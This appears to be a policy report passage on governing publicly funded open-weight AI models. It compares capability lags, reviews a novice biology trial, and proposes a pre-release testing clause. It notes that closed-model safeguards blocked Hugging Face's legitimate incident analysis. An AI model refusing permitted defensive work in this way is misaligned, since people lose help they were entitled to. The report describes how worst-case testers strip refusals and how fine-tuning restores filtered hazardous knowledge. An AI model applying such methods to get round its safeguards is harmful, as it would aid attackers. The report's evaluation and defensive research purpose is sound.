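The marginal-risk argument depends on strong open models already being available, and several groups have measured how strong they are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It counted a model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the benchmark scores.

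On this measure, open models were four months behind on average, or 8 points on the index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. If Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

AISI tested only hacking, giving models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

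AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and the simulated networks had no active defenders. In 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months between open and closed models.

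CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached similar conclusions with partly different tests. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June.

| Tester and date | What it measured | Open model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available each day | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
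| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The October figure appears in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's page of findings on the subject. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the figure doesn't show that the gap widened after July.

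The true gap may be larger than most of these estimates. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones, and that closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects makes a different criticism, that Epoch's and CAISI's coding results may not reflect what people get in practice, because both test with a simple setup while developers train models to work inside more elaborate coding tools.

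Even if the lag were a year, the marginal-risk argument would still have force. Someone who wants a model without outside controls can download one that roughly matches the best closed models of several months earlier, and may not even have to remove its refusals. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and the model refused none. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can already do that gains little from a weaker American model.

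The evidence is thinner for biology. AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. Reflection's comparison of 13 open models is more useful, since all of them outscored human experts on questions about dangerous pathogens.

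### Where Olmo and Trinity stand

No single public test covers Olmo, Trinity and the newest Chinese models under the same conditions. The closest comparison is GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, compares Trinity with three Chinese models. The score for Olmo 3.1 Think comes from a secondary listing, Design for Online's *AllenAI*.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (% correct) | Who reported the score |
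|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 90.4 | CAISI |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.9 | Arcee AI |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 86.2 | Arcee AI |
| GLM-5 | 81.6 | Arcee AI |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 76.3 | Arcee AI |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 59.1 | Design for Online |

Testers use different settings, so a gap of two or three points means little, but Olmo is more than 30 points behind GLM-5.2 and Trinity is 15 behind. Design for Online's *Arcee AI* gives Trinity 75.2, close to Arcee's own figure, so the secondary site seems reasonably reliable on this benchmark. Trinity was also about 18 to 23 points behind the three Chinese models on IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions.

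Independent rankings add limited information. Artificial Analysis' *Arcee AI* gives Trinity 11 on the company's general index, while Design for Online listed it at 31.9 in May, presumably on an older version of the same index. Scores from different versions aren't comparable because the tests behind the index change. Artificial Analysis' *Olmo 3.1 32B Thinkの知能、性能、料金の分析* gives no score for Olmo 3.1 Think on a later version of the index and notes that no company offers the model through a public interface.

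Trinity does better on agent tasks than on science questions. In Arcee's table it scored 88.0 on a simulated airline customer-service test, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 82.0. VentureBeat called it a contender at the frontier because of its PinchBench result. Hacking is also an agent task, so a poor score on science questions doesn't rule out hacking skill. The July reports from AISI and CAISI contain no hacking results for Trinity or Olmo.

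The marginal-risk argument therefore holds up well for Olmo 3. It probably holds for Trinity too, but that depends on an assumption about hacking ability that a public evaluator could check cheaply.

### What a trial with novices found

Benchmarks don't measure what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial on this question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells.

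The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. All participants received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but nobody taught them the procedures. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI companies' safety classifiers, which filter dangerous requests, were switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

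The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so, a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

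After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to more than double the chance of success.

The chat logs help explain why strong benchmark scores didn't lead to more finished experiments. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching someone, and a novice may not notice when a model's answer is wrong.

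Hong and colleagues expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but at the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The tasks were easier than they would be in practice because participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. However, trained biologists or people who are better at using AI might gain more than these novices did. One of the two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body for AI companies. It had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design.

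The models were also from mid-2025. The strongest was probably GPT-5, which participants could use only for the last two weeks. It scores 150.0 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. So open-weight models had roughly matched the trial's models in general ability. If they are also comparable in biology, they would probably give a novice modest help at most. This weakens the case for blocking a release solely because of a high quiz score. The trial is much weaker evidence about newer models, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

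### When the marginal-risk argument would stop working

The argument would fail if a publicly funded model became the strongest open one in a dangerous field. Some closed models are far ahead of anything an attacker can download. CAISI scored the open model GLM-5.2 at 21.4 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 57.2 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into attacks. Kimi K3 has since passed GLM-5.2 but still trails the leading American models by a wide margin, according to a joint British and American test reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An open model that closed this gap would give every attacker capabilities they lack now, whoever had paid for it. It would also shorten the months defenders have to find and fix weaknesses first with the best closed models.

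Neither Ai2 nor Arcee is close to that point, but lack of computing power doesn't rule it out. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 9.7 × 10^24. GS1 would need more than half as much computation as Kimi K2.5 if its design resembles Trinity's, and OMAI's budget could cover a run the size of DeepSeek's. The experiments before a successful run would cost extra, and skilled staff are hard to find. Still, ATOM's goal of American leadership in open models may be achievable, and achieving it would remove the main argument against testing them.

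A model can also lead in one field while scoring near the average overall. Beam ranked near the middle of open models on routine laboratory knowledge but narrowly first on dangerous pathogens. A funder that exempted every model with an average general score from risk evaluation would have missed that lead.

A test that compares a new model only with the best existing open model can also miss the combined effect of small improvements. Suppose four developers in turn each publish a model that scores 2 points higher than the best open one on Epoch's index. Each release adds little and would pass the test, but together the four make up the 8-point gap that existed between open and closed models at the start. A funder could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed level of ability that it considers dangerous.

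GS1 raises a different difficulty because it may learn from material no other model has seen. According to Arcee AI, laboratories may contribute experimental data from research facilities, simulation results, and collections on materials and chemistry. Arcee will also train the model on partial results and records of failed work. Published papers often leave these out, and the models in the biology trial lacked such practical knowledge. Training on records of computer work won't teach anyone to handle cells, but it could make GS1 unusually good at planning and repairing technical projects. Strong Chinese models, which never had the same training, would then be a poor guide to what GS1 adds.

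This may not make GS1 dangerous. The areas Arcee listed first are updating scientific code, analysing experiments, running simulations, materials science and energy systems, which have less obvious links to weapons than work on viruses. However, DOE's wider open-model programme also includes biology, according to *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, August 2026). A later model in the series could therefore be trained on biological material that was not used to train GS1, and a clean evaluation of GS1 would not cover that model.

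## What could a funder require, and what would it cost?

An agency that wants to know what GS1 or a later OMAI model adds to existing risks could ask for at least six things. The table lists them from least to most burdensome for the developer.

| Requirement | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The developer publishes its data sources, test results and known limits | Nobody checks it, and it can omit tests the developer never ran |
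| Dangerous-capability tests | The developer tests the model as released on biology, chemistry and hacking | Refusals can hide what the model knows |
| Worst-case tests | A tester disables the refusals, and may train the copy further | The result depends on the tester's skill and budget |
| Data filtering | The developer removes hazardous material before training | An attacker can supply the missing material |
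| Staged release | A small group gets access first | Control ends when the weights are public |
| Outside review with power to delay | Someone independent tests the model and an official decides | It needs an evaluator with enough staff |

Requiring documentation would cost little, because NSF already collects reports and Ai2 already publishes most of what an agency would want. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered, so outsiders can't compare precautions. An award could list what the card must contain. This requirement would change more at Arcee, which has no public safety results for Trinity, than at Ai2.

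Tests of the released model need more care, because refusals can keep an agency from learning what the model knows. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model with long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The model scored zero because it refused to answer, but a copy that OpenAI had retrained to comply beat the experts' reference score of about 20 percent.

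Some tests are also easy to game. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part of WMDP, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Ai2 took its only measure of Olmo 3's dangerous knowledge from WMDP. A condition that only requires developers to "test for dangerous capabilities" would let them choose a weak test, so the award should name the tests.

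### OpenAI's worst-case study

The gpt-oss biology scores come from the best public example of a worst-case test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least $1 million for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained one copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, another to be as good as possible at biology with a web browser, and others to be as good as possible at hacking. They published only an outline of the method and kept the modified weights private.

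They compared these copies with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat.

The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but some of its leads were within the margin of error. On four more tests run with SecureBio, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training on that skill.

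OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking contests, but its score on professional-level challenges barely changed. No version beat o3. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts offline, but not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

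These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The study may overstate how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, because OpenAI did not retrain those models for harm and so underestimated their worst case. But OpenAI was judging its own product, its training sets for the study were small, and a team with better tools around the model might have got more out of it.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. There was less to gain on the hacking tests, because the original model had never refused them. An evaluator could therefore have caught most of the change at a fraction of the cost by disabling refusals and attaching a browser, without further training. This shortcut may work less well for a small developer's model, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily before the study and a less polished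 model could have more room to improve with further training.

Few developers have done a similar study. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. The Apertus team ran a lighter version, checking a copy of its model without refusals.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only what they removed from the data. A filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strict version dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage and 9 percent in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a small classifier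 rechecked the documents flagged in the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless.

They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about biological threats. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps (a step is one update of the weights). The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, and filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests outside biology. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid an alternative safeguard but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

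The filtered models still answered questions well when given a passage containing the relevant dangerous information. A second safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The evidence is also limited to multiple-choice questions and to models that are weak for their size.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one fine-tuning run of this kind costs only about $50. Suitable data is harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions, a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous material, cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly hazardous material to need more expertise.

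A fully open developer could lose that advantage by publishing its data. Ai2 publishes both the text it trained Olmo 3 on and the larger pool it selected from. If it filtered hazardous biology out of the training text but left it in the pool, an attacker could compare the two and recover a ready-made training set. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed. An award that required filtering would have to allow Ai2 to do the same, which would somewhat reduce the openness that NSF is paying for.

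### What work in 2026 has added

Newer experiments suggest that filtering gets more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. It reports that filtering made training 7,000 times less efficient for medicine at 1.8 billion parameters. Nobody has published a similar test near a trillion parameters.

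The October study by Maiwald and colleagues is less encouraging and closer to what OMAI plans to do. They trained protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, and left their other predictions almost unchanged. But fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79.

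The damage was also uneven, falling mostly on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the largest filtered model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as the unfiltered one. An agency that required "no viral data" would therefore get less protection than it might expect. The difficulty of collecting data also helps protect a filtered language model, but an attacker could get viral sequences from public databases.

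OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss supports the same conclusion. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity text and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as one would expect from its general ability. Halving those datasets is a much milder step than O'Brien and colleagues took. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering works better on broad subjects than on narrow behaviours. This is a problem for a science funder, because its researchers may need the subject being filtered. GS1's first uses are in areas such as materials and energy, so DOE could probably require Arcee to leave out most virology, but it could not require that of a later model built for biology.

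Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems. Several limit what an agency can sensibly write into an award:

- There is no standard way to test a modified model, and results change with the settings the tester chooses.
- Nobody knows which of the many possible modifications an evaluator has to try and which are redundant.
- Hacking and defending computers use much of the same knowledge, so filtering out one may remove the other.
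- A model might infer dangerous facts from harmless documents that any filter would pass.
- No safeguard yet stops a modified model from using dangerous information that it looks up.

Nobody can build a "tamper-proof" model, so no recipient could meet an award condition that required one. An agency can still require a particular test by a particular date and decide in advance how it will treat a bad result.

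### Staged release and outside review

In the simplest kind of staged release, people use the model on the developer's servers before anyone can download it. The developer can then watch for unexpected uses and fix problems while it still can. Thinking Machines Lab, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed moving from monitored access to full open weights as the evidence supports it, according to SmarterX. DOE and Arcee already give selected contributors early access to GS1. However, a malicious user has an incentive to behave well until the weights are released.

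Casper and colleagues also discuss more technical half-measures, such as keeping some of the model's layers on the developer's server or making the model run only on secure hardware. None is ready for large models, and a scientist who needs the whole model would object to all of them.

Understaffing can weaken outside review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a release under the proposal, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish on time.

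The August federal testing framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Tech Brew's explanation raises a different objection, that a government review might be ineffective because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. This is a good reason not to review the safeguards, but a reviewer can still measure what the model does without them before publication.

### Would two recent proposals suit a grant?

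Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security, including against Chinese firms that train on their models' answers. In October 2026, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer for the conservative Manhattan Institute, proposed giving that protection to companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

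They argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are one-offs that nobody can plan around. They also point to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Safeguards on the leading American models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the intrusion, so its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. The case shows a drawback of relying on closed models in an emergency.

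An offer of antitrust protection would not work as a grant term, because only Congress can make it and it would be worth very little to Ai2 or Arcee. A funder could more easily require scheduled releases combined with independent evaluation. NSF already pays Ai2 for a series of open models, so it has the releases and could add the evaluation. It would have to let release dates slip after a bad result, or the evaluator would be under pressure to pass the model to meet the schedule. Gupta, Fuller and Speer accept that few models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and still be safe to publish.

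*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025; reposted February 2026), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tying a model's degree of openness to how much safety its developer can demonstrate. National AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and testing methods. A developer could present a safety case, a structured argument that links specific claims about a model to evidence. The report includes funders among the organisations that should help bring this about.

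Özcan and colleagues' strongest argument is that companies now apply different safety standards. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an R1 update that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the R1 update may have been the safer of the two, but there was no common test to settle the question.

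Tiers suit a grant better than the antitrust trade does, because an agency can define them in an award without new legislation. But Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be "effectively mitigated", and no known safeguard withstands a determined attacker who has the weights. Applied strictly, their standard of proof could keep a capable model closed even when stronger ones are already free to download. A funder would do better to ask how much risk the model adds beyond that of models already available.

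### A release gate for a trillion-parameter science model

Suppose NSF or DOE funds a trillion-parameter science model through a cooperative agreement, and the developer has promised to publish the weights. The clause below is an illustration based on the evidence above and on the kind of hold point agencies already use for other purposes. Neither agency has published a clause like it.

1. The clause covers every model that the recipient trains with the award's money, data or computing time.
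2. At least 60 days before the planned release, the recipient gives a near-final copy to CAISI, and the agency pays CAISI to test it. Laboratory scientists who did not work on the model write any tasks that need specialist knowledge.
3. CAISI tests the copy as the recipient intends to publish it, and again with its refusals disabled and a web browser attached. It tests the strongest downloadable models in the same two ways. The subjects are biology, chemistry and hacking, plus nuclear materials if the training data came from DOE.
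4. The model passes unless it clearly beats every downloadable model in one of those subjects, or is the first open-weight model to reach a danger level fixed in the award.
5. CAISI reports within 30 days. If the model passes, the grants officer confirms this within five days and the recipient may publish.
6. If the model fails, CAISI has 30 more days to test a copy with further training in the subject concerned. Three officials, one each from the agency, CAISI and a department with expertise in that subject, then have ten days to decide. They can allow the release, ask for changes, restrict the weights to vetted researchers, or withhold them for six months at a time.
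7. If CAISI misses its first deadline by 15 days, the recipient may publish, provided it has certified that its own tests show a pass.
8. Weights that the officials restrict or withhold count as delivered under the award.
9. The recipient publishes the results, without details that would help an attacker.

Item 4 includes a comparison with downloadable models to protect developers whose models add nothing new. It also includes a fixed threshold because small increases can add up, as Wallace and colleagues also warn. Beam's lead of 0.3 points on dangerous pathogens, for example, would be too small to fail the comparison.

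The fixed level is the hardest part to write. Beating experts on a quiz wouldn't work as the level, because all 13 open models in Reflection's comparison already did that on pathogens. A practical task would be better, such as completing a simulated network attack without hints, or finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols as well as the top fifth of experts. OpenAI uses the protocol task as an indicator. CAISI would have to check what open models can already do when the award is signed and set the level above that.

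CAISI tests the model but does not decide alone, because whoever decides must also weigh the scientific value lost to a delay. The programme officer would be a poor choice to decide, since that person has a stake in the project's success and may know nothing about weapons. Item 7 still has the weakness that the Institute for Security and Technology found, because the alternative is an open-ended pause like NIH's. Paying for CAISI's time in advance should make missed deadlines rare.

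Under item 8, a recipient can hold back a model without breaching its promise to release open models. If the recipient trains the model substantially further after the tests, CAISI would have to repeat them.

### What the gate would cost

One percent of OMAI's $152 million is $1.52 million. Published figures cover only some of what a gate would need, and the estimates below are for one large model.

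| Item | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 long hacking attempts | AISI's $46 per attempt with GLM-5.2 | $13,800 |
| A new private test set | What the WMDP datasets and questions cost | $200,000 or more |
| Filtering 17 trillion tokens | Chip time used by O'Brien and colleagues, at $4 an hour | $356,000 |
| Subtotal | | About $570,000 |
| Further training for a worst-case test | Lowest attacker budget that fits Wallace and colleagues' assumption | $1 million |
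| Total before staff | | About $1.57 million |

Filtering is not part of the gate, but an agency could require it separately. O'Brien and colleagues used 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, to filter data for a model trained on 550 billion tokens. Trinity's 17 trillion tokens are about 31 times as many:

2,880 chip-hours × 31 × $4 ≈ $357,000

The table's figure is slightly lower because it uses the unrounded ratio. Ai2's training costs imply a price closer to $2 an hour, which would halve the cost.

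Without the worst-case training, 1 percent of OMAI's budget would leave about $950,000 for staff. No source gives a price for expert evaluators. Assuming each costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the money would pay for about three for a year. That should be enough to test one large model thoroughly and several small ones more briefly.

The worst-case training would use up the 1 percent before anyone was paid. An agency could budget 2 percent, or hold back the $1 million until a model fails the first test. The second option makes more sense for OMAI, since few of its models are likely to be the best open models available. The $1 million is also the low end of the range Wallace and colleagues had in mind, and retraining a trillion-parameter model could cost much more than retraining gpt-oss.

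The gate would delay a passing model's release by up to 35 days, though most of that time could overlap with the recipient's final preparations. Scientists could use a hosted version in the meantime. The recipient would lose some of the attention a new release gets, which matters more to a company than to Ai2.

A fixed cost would be hardest on small companies. Arcee spent about $20 million on the whole Trinity effort. One test set, at roughly $200,000, would be 1 percent of that, and $1.52 million would be almost 8 percent. The agency should therefore pay for the evaluation itself. It could also reuse one private test set for every model it funds, as long as the questions stay out of the training data.
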